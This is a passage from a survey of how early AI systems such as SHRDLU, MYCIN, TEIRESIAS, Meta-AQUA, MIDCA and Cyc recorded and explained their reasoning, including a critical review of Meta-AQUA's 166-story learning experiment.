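The list of nogoods also loses part of the history. When S by itself becomes a nogood, the system deletes {Q, S} from the list because the shorter entry covers it. The justification for {Q, S} remains in the store, but the list no longer contains the combination that made the program abandon the queue.

### Programs that interpreted language this way

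Language was an obvious application, since a reader often has to revise an interpretation partway through a sentence. Zernik and Brown, in *Default Reasoning in Natural Language Processing* (1988), connected a parser to a system of Doyle's type. One of their examples arrives in three pieces:

1. "John needed a new battery. He took it". By default, "took" means physically moving something and "it" means the battery.
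2. "up with his dad". The program now recognises the phrase "take something up with someone". John is raising an issue, and "it" means his need for a battery.
3. "from the basement". John is carrying the battery after all.

At the third piece, the program restores its first interpretation by marking it in again. It does not have to recompute anything.

Wirén, in *Incremental Parsing and Reason Maintenance* (1990), doubted that this would work on a larger scale. As the grammar grows, more default rules compete, and the system has to search for the source of a contradiction more often. Wirén notes that the one example Zernik and Brown work out explicitly involves a single default rule, and that they give no general policy for choosing between incompatible assumptions.

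Nishida, Liu and colleagues, in *Maintaining Consistency and Plausibility in Integrated Natural Language Understanding* (1988), built on de Kleer's design instead. A record of contradictions does not determine which reading to try next, so they added a component that estimates how probable each environment is. The program always continues with the most probable one.

In their example, a professor asks a clerk in Japanese, "Could you lend me the key?" There are three keys, and the professor has just mentioned wanting to photocopy some books. The program gives a probability of 2/3 to reading the opening syllables as *kagi*, "key", and 1/3 to reading *ka* as a separate word. Given *kagi*, it assigns 1/2 to the key of the photocopying room, 1/3 to the library key and 1/6 to the meeting-room key. These three values are fixed in advance, and the program assigns them by ranking the keys according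 to how closely each is connected with photocopying in a network of concepts.

The photocopying-room key therefore has an overall probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This ties with the separate word *ka*, and the program pursued the key. If the professor rejects this interpretation, the program records the combination as contradictory and rescales the others by Bayes' rule. On these figures, *ka* rises to 1/2, the library key to 1/3 and the meeting-room key to 1/6. The program would have to eliminate *ka* before it got to the library key, which fits Nishida and colleagues' remark that it gets there "eventually".

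Several other projects used assumption-based records. Wirén describes a program by Charniak and Goldman that treated each possible word sense or referent of a noun phrase as an assumption with a probability. Ng and Mooney (1990) defined an interpretation as a proof of what the sentences state, using the knowledge base and added assumptions. For "John was happy. The exam was easy", the proof involves John succeeding in the exam. They followed this with *An Efficient First-Order Horn-Clause Abduction System Based on the ATMS* (1991). *The NP Manual*, by Myers, documents a program from a telephone-interpreting laboratory near Kyoto that infers speakers' plans from what they say and also contains an assumption-based system.

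There is little evidence that any of this improved interpretation. Neither Zernik and Brown nor Nishida and colleagues report a test on a body of text, and the Japanese program had only a small experimental grammar. A chart parser also provides part of the benefit without truth maintenance. It keeps a table of partial analyses so that it never builds the same one twice, and Wirén shows that this table closely resembles de Kleer's store. An ordinary chart cannot be used to explain an analysis because it does not record which word senses the analysis ultimately depends on, but Wirén considered those dependencies simple to add.

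### Current systems

Parts of the method are still in use. Cyc, the subject of a later section, stores arguments for and against a statement. Drools, an open-source business rules engine, lets a rule add a fact "logically", which means the engine removes the fact once the conditions that supported it no longer hold.

Nogoods have been used most widely in SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which of its choices contributed, stores a constraint that forbids that combination, and jumps back past choices that did not contribute. A long run can produce millions of these constraints, so solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful.

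## SHRDLU and MYCIN: answering "why" from stored steps

A truth maintenance system records what supports a conclusion, but not what the program was trying to achieve when it drew the conclusion. People who ask "Why did you do that?" usually want to know the purpose. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, could answer such questions in 1971, but only about a simulated robot hand that moved toy blocks and pyramids on a table. It discussed these moves with a user in typed English.

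### SHRDLU's memory of its goals

In a sample conversation in Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), the user asks SHRDLU to stack both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU chooses a green cube. A green pyramid is standing on the small red cube that is to go on top, so SHRDLU moves the pyramid out of the way first.

Later the user asks when SHRDLU picked up the pyramid, and then asks "why" five times in a row. Each answer is the goal one level higher:

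| Action | Reason SHRDLU gave |
|---|---|
| Picking up the green pyramid | Getting rid of it |
| Getting rid of the pyramid | Clearing the red cube |
| Clearing the red cube | Putting that cube on a large green cube |
| Putting the red cube there | Stacking up the three blocks |
| Stacking up the three blocks | The user's request |

The user then asks how SHRDLU built the stack. SHRDLU lists the three blocks in the order it put them down. It leaves out the pyramid because a "how" answer covers only the goals directly below the one asked about.

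Winograd wrote the block-moving procedures in a version of PLANNER, in which a procedure that pursues one goal can call others for its subgoals. Since PLANNER's control stack kept nothing about finished procedures, Winograd had the more important ones store an entry when they finished, such as

`(#PICKUP E2 :B1)`

which means that event E2 was the picking up of block B1. Along with the name E2, SHRDLU stored a start time, an end time and a reason. The clock advanced by one whenever anything moved. The reason was the name of the nearest higher goal that SHRDLU was also recording, or a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to". To answer "why", the program looked up the reason and turned it into English.

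The record omitted individual hand movements and included a pick-up only if the user had asked for one. SHRDLU used a stored event, in which it had put the pyramid somewhere, to infer that it had picked the pyramid up. It planned a whole task before moving anything, and if a planned move interfered with a later goal, PLANNER erased that move from the plan. The user could not ask about moves that SHRDLU had considered and given up.

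The record also left out SHRDLU's interpretation of language. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, and SHRDLU rejected the one in which the pyramid is already on the block, since that made no sense in the current scene. But its "why" answers came only from its memory of moving blocks, so a user could not find out why it had preferred one reading of a sentence.

### Climbing and descending MYCIN's goal tree

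MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics rather than interpreting texts. It kept a fuller record of its reasoning than SHRDLU did, including the rules that had failed. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN answered questions from that record.

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of rules. Rule 037, for example, applies to an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold.

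The program worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity, and each fact those rules needed became a new goal. Where it had no rules for a goal, it asked the physician. It stored all this in a "history tree" of goals, with the questions it had asked and the rules it had tried for each. If a rule failed, the tree also recorded why. This is one branch of the tree in an example from Scott and colleagues:

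```
Goal: identity of organism 1
  Rule 003 needs the category
    Goal: category of organism 1
      Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught the infection
        Goal: caught in hospital?   (question 15)
```

When MYCIN asks question 15, the physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one it is asking about. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves one goal up the tree. It explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and prints Rule 003.

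The HOW command goes down the tree. If the physician types HOW 1.3, the number of the condition about oxygen, MYCIN shows that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it cannot tolerate oxygen. If the physician types HOW 1.1, the number of the condition about the staining test, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

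Physicians could also ask in ordinary English about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found that only Rule 033 could have suggested it. That rule requires a round organism, and this one was a rod. Another user asked why MYCIN had not used Rule 112. The rule needed the organism's identity, which MYCIN was trying to determine, and the program could print the circular chain of four rules.

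The methods behind these answers were simple. MYCIN recognised questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 patterns. It could put any rule into English because every rule used the same 60 building blocks, each with its own template. When an expert added a rule made from those blocks, nobody had to write an explanation for it.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter by members of the project, traces the WHY command back to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that printed the current rule as LISP code. The team realised that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added HOW and the history tree. The chapter also describes some limits of this design. Each question had to be complete in itself, because MYCIN ignored the earlier conversation, and some simple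 questions had four or five possible meanings depending on what the user already knew.

### TEIRESIAS: using the trace to find a missing rule

Davis also used the record to correct MYCIN. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert find which piece of MYCIN's knowledge had caused a mistake.

In the worked example, MYCIN concludes that a patient's infection may come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS first traces the wrong answer to Rule 184, which suggests *Pseudomonas* for certain gram-negative rods whose category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have classified the organism in the Enterobacteriaceae.

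TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have led to this conclusion, Rules 050 and 116, and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that they should have failed here. A rule must be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that assigns this patient's organism to the Enterobacteriaceae. The expert can answer this much more easily than a general request for knowledge about blood infections.

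The expert types a rule with two conditions. TEIRESIAS at first reads them as four, and the expert corrects this. TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with existing ones and finds that similar rules usually include a condition on where the organism entered the body, so the expert lets it add one. TEIRESIAS then reruns the case with the saved answers, and the new rule corrects all three errors. *Pseudomonas* disappears because Rule 184 now fails, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appear because another rule needed the category to suggest them.

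TEIRESIAS stores the new rule with its author, the date, the patient and the expert's reason for writing it. This record was useful because experts on the project had sometimes come across an old rule and been unable to see why anyone had added it.

The example shows how the method works, but not how often it would succeed. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, chosen to demonstrate as many features as possible, and TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". The method assumes that the part of MYCIN that applies the rules is correct, and that the expert can follow how it applies them.

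### What a faithful trace could not teach

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, built a tutoring program called GUIDON on the idea that students might learn from MYCIN's rules if the rules contained medical experts' knowledge. The results were disappointing. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) attributes this to two kinds of knowledge missing from the rules.

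The first was the medical reason for a rule. One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people want to avoid. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information. Its trace would correctly show that it had rejected tetracycline because of the patient's age, but a student would still not know why age mattered.

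When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many also could not, or did so slowly and without confidence. The steps between age and tetracycline are the same for every patient, so an experienced physician does not need to go through them.

The second was strategy. The order of MYCIN's questions depended partly on how the experts had arranged the conditions within each rule, and MYCIN had no record of their reasons. It also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. So if a student wanted to know why MYCIN had asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, which wouldn't help the student learn to diagnose meningitis.

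Even conditions within the same rule can have different purposes. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children are not. The trace presents both conditions in the same way, as if both were evidence about the infection.

### XPLAIN: recording how the program was designed

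William Swartout found a similar gap in a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much larger than its useful dose. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was due to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program contained the instruction to reduce the dose, but not the reason for it.

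Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to following a recipe. A cook can bake a cake without knowing why it contains baking powder, and a program can give good advice without any record of the reasoning its programmers did when they designed its methods.

Swartout solved this by having another program, an automatic programmer, write the adviser and record its decisions. The automatic programmer built the adviser's steps by combining medical facts from a domain model with methods from a set of domain principles. One fact was that low potassium in the blood and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm. One method was how to allow for factors that increase a patient's sensitivity to a drug. XPLAIN could then look up the facts and methods behind a step and explain why low potassium calls for a smaller dose.

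This supplies reasons that MYCIN's history tree lacked, but only for a program built this way from the start. It also does not cover one kind of question from the trials. When the digitalis program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one subject did not know whether "stable" included kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before. To resolve that, XPLAIN would have needed some account of what the user thought the word meant.

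### Should an explanation follow the program's own path?

Clancey considered rewriting MYCIN's rules so that the program itself reasoned through the medical causes. He saw that a program that always reasoned this way might explain itself well but diagnose inefficiently, because physicians often cannot observe the intermediate steps of an infection, such as the route an organism took through the body. They diagnose from looser associations instead, and use the causal story afterwards to check that everything fits.

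Clancey therefore wrote a separate program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules in terms of how infections develop. One rule links alcoholism with a bacterium called *Diplococcus*. To explain the link, the program adds reasoning about the patient's lungs that MYCIN had not done. An alcoholic may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry organisms into the lungs, and is also more susceptible to infection.

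Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, made a general case for treating explanation as a separate problem from the original reasoning. They argued that an explanation that is little more than a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. In their approach, a program may substantially reorganise the original reasoning and add further knowledge to support the result.

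Such an account can persuade people without being true of the system. In the *Pseudomonas* example, a program designed to justify MYCIN's first answer could have stated, correctly, that *Pseudomonas* is a gram-negative rod and can infect the blood, and a physician might well have accepted this. But MYCIN had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because it had failed to work out the organism's category, and the expert found the missing rule only through the trace. The same concern applies to the reasoning that language models generate for their answers, which a later section discusses.

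An inaccurate explanation can still be useful. Clancey mentions that medical students long learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria "eating glucose". Biologists have since discredited that account, but it still helps students remember a correct rule. It would be little help in working out why the rule had failed in an unusual case.

The best kind of explanation depends on its purpose. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five purposes: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A reconstructed argument may serve the last three better than a trace does, but it can mislead someone who is debugging, because it may hide the step that needs correcting. A system can reasonably offer both if it keeps the trace and tells users which one they are reading.

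The Stanford group surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. The survey did not show how explanations affected their decisions.

An experiment to find out which kind of explanation improves people's judgement would have to include some bad advice and measure how often users reject it. If it measured only how readily they accepted the program's conclusions, a convincing justification of a wrong conclusion would count as a success.

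## Meta-AQUA: learning from recorded failures in story understanding

TEIRESIAS displayed MYCIN's trace, but a human expert had to decide which step was wrong and supply the missing rule. In the 1990s Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram of the Georgia Institute of Technology built Meta-AQUA, a program meant to do both jobs itself. It processed short stories and explained why the characters acted as they did. When an explanation turned out to be wrong, it examined the trace of its own reasoning, identified the cause of the error, and changed its knowledge base. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes the program and tests whether this self-examination helped it learn.

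Another program supplied the stories in a formal representation, so Meta-AQUA had to interpret events but never had to parse English or choose between two senses of a word.

### The dog that barked at a vase

In one story, a police officer and a dog enter the house where Elvis, a musician, is lodging. The dog sniffs a vase and barks at it. The officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests Elvis.

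Meta-AQUA had general facts about dogs and a stored case of gun smuggling, but no information about police dogs. Its definition of "bark" required an animate target, so it treated a dog barking at a vase as an anomaly and generated the question of why the dog had barked. It retrieved the explanation that dogs bark when something threatens them, which led to the tentative explanation that the vase had threatened the dog. It found nothing to confirm this and set the question aside. Near the end, a sentence gave the real reason, which was that the dog barks at the vase if it detects the drug. This sentence caused the program to return to the question and contradicted its tentative explanation.

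The trace had an entry for each stage of this work: noticing that an event needed explaining, generating an explanation, and verifying it. Each entry had four parts. For the guess about the vase, the parts would hold roughly the following.

| Part of the entry | What it records | In this story |
|---|---|---|
| Input analysis | What prompted the step | A dog barked at something inanimate |
| Goal | What the step should achieve | Explain why the dog barked |
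| Choice of strategy | The method, and the grounds for choosing it | Reuse an old explanation, because memory holds one for barking dogs |
| Execution | The result and any side effects | "The vase threatened the dog" |

The choice of strategy is a control decision stored with its grounds, which Hearsay-II's blackboard and de Kleer's labels both lacked.

### Five kinds of failure and sixteen causes

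To detect a failure, Meta-AQUA compared what it had expected with what the story later established. Cox and Ram distinguish five ways in which the two can fail to match:

- Contradiction: the program expected one thing and something else happened, as with the vase.
- Unexpected success: the program expected its reasoning to fail, but it worked.
- Impasse: the program tried to find an explanation and could not, and the answer came later.
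- Surprise: the program made no attempt at a prediction, and the outcome showed that it should have.
- False expectation: the program expected an event and nothing happened.

These are only symptoms. A contradiction may come from a false belief or from a true belief that the program applied in the wrong place, so Cox and Ram list the causes separately. The knowledge, goals, methods or input that reasoning needs may be missing or wrong. The program may also have the right item but fail to select it.

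| What went wrong | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Novel situation | Incorrect domain knowledge |
| Selection of knowledge from memory | Missing association | Erroneous association |
| Goals | Missing goal | Poor goal |
| Selection of a goal | Forgotten goal | Poor selection |
| Reasoning method | Missing behaviour | Flawed behaviour |
| Selection of a method | Missing heuristic | Flawed heuristic |
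| Input | Missing input | Noise |
| Selection of input | Missing context | Incorrect context |

The working program could diagnose only the four causes in the top two rows. It could not conclude that its goals were poor or that its reasoning method was flawed.

### From the wrong explanation to a changed knowledge base

Meta-AQUA repaired its knowledge in three stages. The first, blame assignment, was to find the cause of the failure it had observed. The program had a library of failure patterns, each a general causal account of one kind of mistake. It looked up a pattern by the type of failure and tried to fit it to the trace. If the pattern's conditions did not hold, it tried another.

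The pattern that fitted the vase story describes a program that encounters something new, applies an old explanation, and then learns that a different explanation is correct. Meta-AQUA used the pattern to identify three faults: the definition of "bark" was too narrow, the knowledge base had no explanation involving drug detection, and the program had retrieved the threat explanation where it did not apply. The pattern also fits other stories, including one in which a girl called Lynn hit a ball. The only reason for hitting an object in Meta-AQUA's knowledge base was to hurt it, so the program inferred that this was Lynn's reason.

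The program then chose what to learn. Each failure pattern came with a list of learning goals, which are desired changes to the knowledge base. Here the goals were to reconcile the program's definition of "bark" with the event in the story and to distinguish the two explanations. The program kept the threat explanation, which is true of many dogs. Distinguishing the two also required a general version of the new explanation, so the program added a subgoal to create one.

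The last stage was building a learning plan. Meta-AQUA gave its goals to Nonlin, a planner of the kind that researchers use for stacking toy blocks. Nonlin had a description of what each learning method required and what it changed, and it produced this plan:

1. Widen the definition of "bark" so that the target can be any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation, from this dog and this vase to dogs that detect contraband in containers.
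3. Index the general explanation, so that memory can retrieve it.
4. Index the two explanations against each other: threat for animate targets, detection for containers.

Meta-AQUA then read a story in which a police dog barks at a refrigerator. It detected no anomaly, and it predicted contraband in the refrigerator before the story mentioned any.

### Forgetting an explanation

The new index was still too narrow. *Machines that Forget* (Cox, 1994) describes how the program processed a story in which a police dog barks at a pile of dirty clothes with marijuana underneath. The clothes are neither animate nor a container, so the program retrieved neither explanation from memory and reached an impasse, although its knowledge base contained the right answer.

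Forgetting is awkward to record because it is something that did not happen. Cox and Ram solved this by adapting Doyle's "in" and "out" marks. An explanation can be in the knowledge base but out of working memory, and the trace can record both.

The program could not at first determine whether it had forgotten the explanation or never had it. It inferred from the rest of the story that the dog had detected the drug, generalised this as if it were new, and began to store it. In doing so, it found a similar explanation already in memory. It merged the two and indexed the result under hiding places, a category that covers both containers and things that conceal what is beneath them. Its goal had changed from acquiring knowledge to reorganising it. The method would not suit a large memory, since Cox and Ram admit that it finds the old explanation only at "an unacceptable search cost".

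### Why repairs can interfere

The vase story shows two ways a program can go wrong if it skips the learning goals and attaches a standard repair to each cause.

The order of the steps matters because generalising and indexing the new explanation both use the definition of "bark". If the program does them before widening the definition, it indexes the explanation under an outdated definition. Nonlin, the planner, avoided this in the same way that it avoids putting block A on block B when B still has to move. The description of the indexing step included the condition that nothing may alter the definition afterwards, so Nonlin placed the widening earlier.

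The other problem is that the faults overlap. Suppose one routine files the detection explanation under the features of the vase story, and another refiles the threat explanation so that those features no longer retrieve it. Even if both routines work correctly, the two sets of conditions may not be separate, and the next story about a barking dog might retrieve both explanations. To prevent this, the program has to index each explanation with respect to the other, which a routine that responds to only one fault would not do.

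In a simpler example from Cox and Ram, one learning method deletes memory items in which the program has little confidence, and another raises its confidence in items that have proved useful. If the deletion comes first, it removes some useful items before the other method can strengthen them.

### The experiment with 166 stories

Cox and Ram tested the value of learning goals using stories from Tale-Spin, an existing story generator. Tale-Spin gave a character a problem, such as boredom or thirst, and simulated attempts to solve it, with random events along the way. Cox and Ram added Elvis, the police officer, drug raids and several hiding places. The modified program produced 166 stories, averaging 29 sentences each, which were divided into six sequences.

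Meta-AQUA processed each sequence under three conditions, starting each time from the same initial knowledge. In the first, it worked as described above. In the second, it still diagnosed each failure from the trace, but called a learning method for each cause in random order, with no learning goals and no planner. In the third, it did not learn.

For each anomalous or interesting event, the program scored one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct.

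| Run | Stories | No learning | Random repairs | Planned repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 50 | 81 | 85 |
| 2 | 30 | 43 | 98 | 106 |
| 3 | 28 | 60 | 102 | 120 |
| 4 | 24 | 46 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 22 | 27 | 49 | 57 |
| 6 | 28 | 54 | 66 | 103 |
| Average | 27.7 | 46.7 | 76.0 | 93.7 |

On average, Meta-AQUA scored 103 percent higher with planned repairs than with no learning, and 66 percent higher with random repairs. Cox and Ram conclude that learning goals give about one and a half times the improvement that random repairs do. In points, the advantage of planned over random repairs ranged from 5 percent in run 1 to 56 percent in run 6.

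They call the difference significant but report no statistical test. Planned repairs did better in all six runs, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries if the two methods were equally good. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain for stories of this kind, but its size is much less so.

A program can earn many points just by asking questions. With no learning, Meta-AQUA earned 32 of its 46 points in run 4 this way. It also treated any concept it had recently learned about as interesting, so learning could raise the score by prompting more questions. The number of correct answers is better evidence than the score. In run 4, Meta-AQUA gave 25 correct answers with planned repairs, 7 with random repairs and 1 with no learning. It also needed only 8 attempts at learning with planned repairs, compared with 26 with random repairs. But Cox and Ram singled out run 4 because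 it had the most interactions between learning methods, so it is probably a favourable case.

Their abstract adds that applying learning methods in arbitrary order can be worse than not learning at all. Their example is one story in run 4, where the system scored 6 points with random repairs and 7 with no learning. Over each complete run, though, it did better with random repairs than with no learning.

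### Did the trace produce the gain?

The experiment cannot test this, because both learning conditions used the trace and assigned blame with the failure patterns. Comparing them measures what learning goals and planning add once the program has a diagnosis.

Cox's doctoral thesis on the same program, *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (1996), acknowledges the gap. It suggests that most of the benefit might come from blame assignment, and proposes two further conditions. In one, the program would go directly from the symptom to learning goals, without a diagnosis, and in the other, directly to a learning method. Cox left both for future research, and the 1999 paper still lists removing blame assignment as future work.

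Even the planner's value is hard to judge from a comparison with random order. Meta-AQUA had only four learning methods, so a programmer could have worked out a sensible fixed order, such as always changing definitions before indexing. That would have been a much stronger baseline. It might have produced most of the gain without any planning, although it would not have helped the program detect that it had forgotten an explanation.

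The designers also largely anticipated the failures. They wrote every failure pattern in the library, and the program could not add new ones. Cox left open whether a small set of patterns could cover most mistakes, and worried that a program would lack a firm basis for revising the patterns it used to decide what to learn. The designers controlled the generator too, and Cox reports removing one character and the problem of hunger from it to get a more even spread of failures.

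Tale-Spin also supplied the correct explanations. The vase story ends with a sentence about why the dog barked, so Meta-AQUA could discover its mistake by reading on. Most texts don't include such explanations, and a program reading them would have to detect its mistakes on its own. Meta-AQUA also didn't check whether a repair had worked. Cox and Ram mark the final step of its algorithm, which evaluates the learning, as "not implemented".

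Cox's thesis describes Meta-TS, a sister program that used the same theory to diagnose faulty circuit boards. On 42 real cases from a factory near Atlanta, it was right 71 percent of the time without learning and 76 percent when it learned as it went, a difference of about two cases. With associations a researcher wrote by hand, it reached 86 percent. These results are some evidence that the approach can work outside invented stories, but again there was no version that learned without examining its trace.

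### From Meta-AQUA to MIDCA

Later work in this line tried to make self-diagnosis more general. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) compares Meta-AQUA with the Meta-Cognitive Loop, a module that attaches to another system, such as a robot, and monitors it. The module detects a mismatch between expectation and outcome, assesses the likely cause, and selects a response, such as trying again or asking for help. It classifies failures in abstract terms and estimates their probabilities, so the designer of each new system does not have to list every way it might fail. Its diagnoses are less detailed than Meta-AQUA's, which identify the particular index or definition at fault.

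Cox and colleagues found both programs incomplete because neither had a memory of its experiences or a model of what it knew. Neither could therefore answer questions about which tasks it was good at. They proposed a new design with one cycle for reasoning about the world and another for reasoning about that reasoning.

This became MIDCA, the "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture". *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version whose trace alternates between mental states and mental actions. A mental state lists the current goal, the other goals waiting, the plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations, and the last action taken. The mental actions include perceiving, explaining and planning.

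MIDCA also has expectations about its own reasoning. For example, it expects memory to contain an explanation after it tries to explain a discrepancy. In a simulated garden, it sprays herbicide on an invasive plant, and a native plant next to it dies. MIDCA cannot explain the death because its knowledge base does not include the spray's effect on neighbouring plants. The missing explanation violates the expectation, and MIDCA searches for a failure pattern that fits its trace, much as Meta-AQUA did with the barking dog. It can then set a goal to learn the missing information about spraying.

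## Cyc: testing interpretations by what they imply, and showing the argument

Meta-AQUA and MIDCA could fill a gap in their knowledge only after it had caused a failure. Cyc is an attempt to fill such gaps in advance. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, and for four decades a team has written everyday facts and rules into its knowledge base by hand. With enough of these facts and rules, a program can rule out readings of a sentence that imply something false.

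### Writing down common sense

Cycorp, the company in Austin, Texas, that develops Cyc, finds much of this knowledge by looking at sentences that people understand without effort. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". An employee writes down what a reader needs to know to see this: horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns do not have heads. The employee then looks for the most general version that is still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

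The example comes from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), an essay by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They put Cyc's knowledge base at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and the work of building it at about 2,000 person-years. In 2004 it held just over 2.5 million assertions about 155,000 concepts, according to *The Cyc® System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004).

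Most of the assertions are general rules, because one good rule can replace a huge number of facts. For example, Cyc can infer that no moose is a mouse from the rule that two biological groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. With this rule, nobody has to write a separate statement for each of the about 50 million pairs formed by the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing.

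Cyc's formal language is called CycL. Two of its most common relations matter for what follows. `(isa Snoopy Dog)` means that Snoopy is one particular dog, and `(genls Dog Animal)` means that all dogs are animals. CycL can also express statements about other statements. Cycorp's *Glossary* gives the example

`(beliefs GeorgeWashington (likesAsFriend ThomasJefferson JohnAdams))`

which attributes an opinion about Jefferson to Washington and leaves open whether the opinion is true.

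Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. The assertions in a context share assumptions, such as a date or a fictional setting. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and also assert in its real-world context that there are none. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts in 2023. CycL's relation `ist` serves the same purpose as McCarthy's `Ist(c, p)`, so a designer could give each reading of the trout text its own context.

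### Arguments instead of proofs

Nearly everything in the knowledge base is true only by default, so Cyc often finds reasons both for and against an answer. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and Cyc's rules are that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc collects both arguments and then applies further rules to choose between them. One of these rules ranks specific arguments above general ones, so Cyc chooses Basque. The losing argument stays available to the user, so Cyc does report this kind of rejected alternative.

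Lenat and Marcus show in more detail how Cyc builds a single argument. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc starts by assuming the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Assume that the person is not smiling.
2. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. The person therefore knows that the daughter has accomplished something.
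4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption in step 1.

When a user asks why Cyc thinks the person is smiling, Cyc answers with this chain, translating each step into English with stored templates. The English is readable but stilted.

Cyc also records where its premises came from. If a person or another program entered an assertion, Cyc stores who or what entered it and when. If Cyc deduced the assertion and added it to the knowledge base, it stores the supporting assertions. Cyc has its own truth maintenance system.

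### Semantic Construction Grammar

The part of Cyc closest to the trout example is a program that translates English into CycL. *Semantic Construction Grammar* (Schneider and Witbrock 2021, presented at a conference in 2015) describes how the program uses the knowledge base to choose between readings.

The program interprets text using constructions, each of which pairs a pattern of words with a pattern of logic. It has no separate step that identifies noun phrases and verb phrases. One construction matches any colour followed by any physical thing. Applied to "blue building", it produces a CycL expression for buildings whose main colour is blue. That expression counts as a kind of building, so the program can interpret "big blue building" with another construction, which matches "big" followed by anything that has a size. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" is a construction with no slots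 to fill.

Interpretation has four stages:

1. **Tagging concepts.** Cyc attaches to each word or phrase all the concepts it might stand for. An ambiguous word gets several tags, and the tags may overlap.
2. **Retrieving constructions.** The program looks at a window of text, typically 10 to 12 words or parts of words long, and searches for constructions that match all of it. If it finds none, it shortens the window by one and searches again.
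3. **Applying and testing.** The program fills in the logic of each matching construction and checks the result.
4. **Composing.** The program inserts the meanings of smaller phrases into larger ones. Each success adds an edge to a parse graph, and each new edge sets off another search for constructions that could use it.

In "Barack Obama eats a sandwich", the sandwich first fills the slot in "eats a (something edible)". The resulting event then fills a slot in "(person) (event)", which makes Obama the one who eats. The parse graph resembles the table of a chart parser, described earlier, except that it stores meanings.

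The third stage accepts or rejects each reading based on what it implies. Some tests are part of the construction itself. For example, a construction for a place followed by a movement correctly interprets "intracellular accumulation" as movement into the interior of cells. But it would also wrongly interpret "electron transport" as transport into electrons. To prevent this, an author can add a test that excludes subatomic particles from the first slot.

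If a reading passes these tests, the program checks it against the whole knowledge base. Take "a bank is a kind of company". With the riverside sense of "bank", the sentence becomes

`(genls Bank-Topographical Business)`

which means that every riverbank is a business. The knowledge base already states that nothing is both a riverbank and a company, so the program throws this reading out. Nobody had to write a rule about the word "bank" for this purpose.

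Interpreting "The song has 6 notes" takes a little more knowledge. A note could be a musical note or a written message. Under one rule in Cyc, if something is wholly intangible, the parts counted in this way must be intangible too. A song is intangible and a written message is not, so the notes must be musical.

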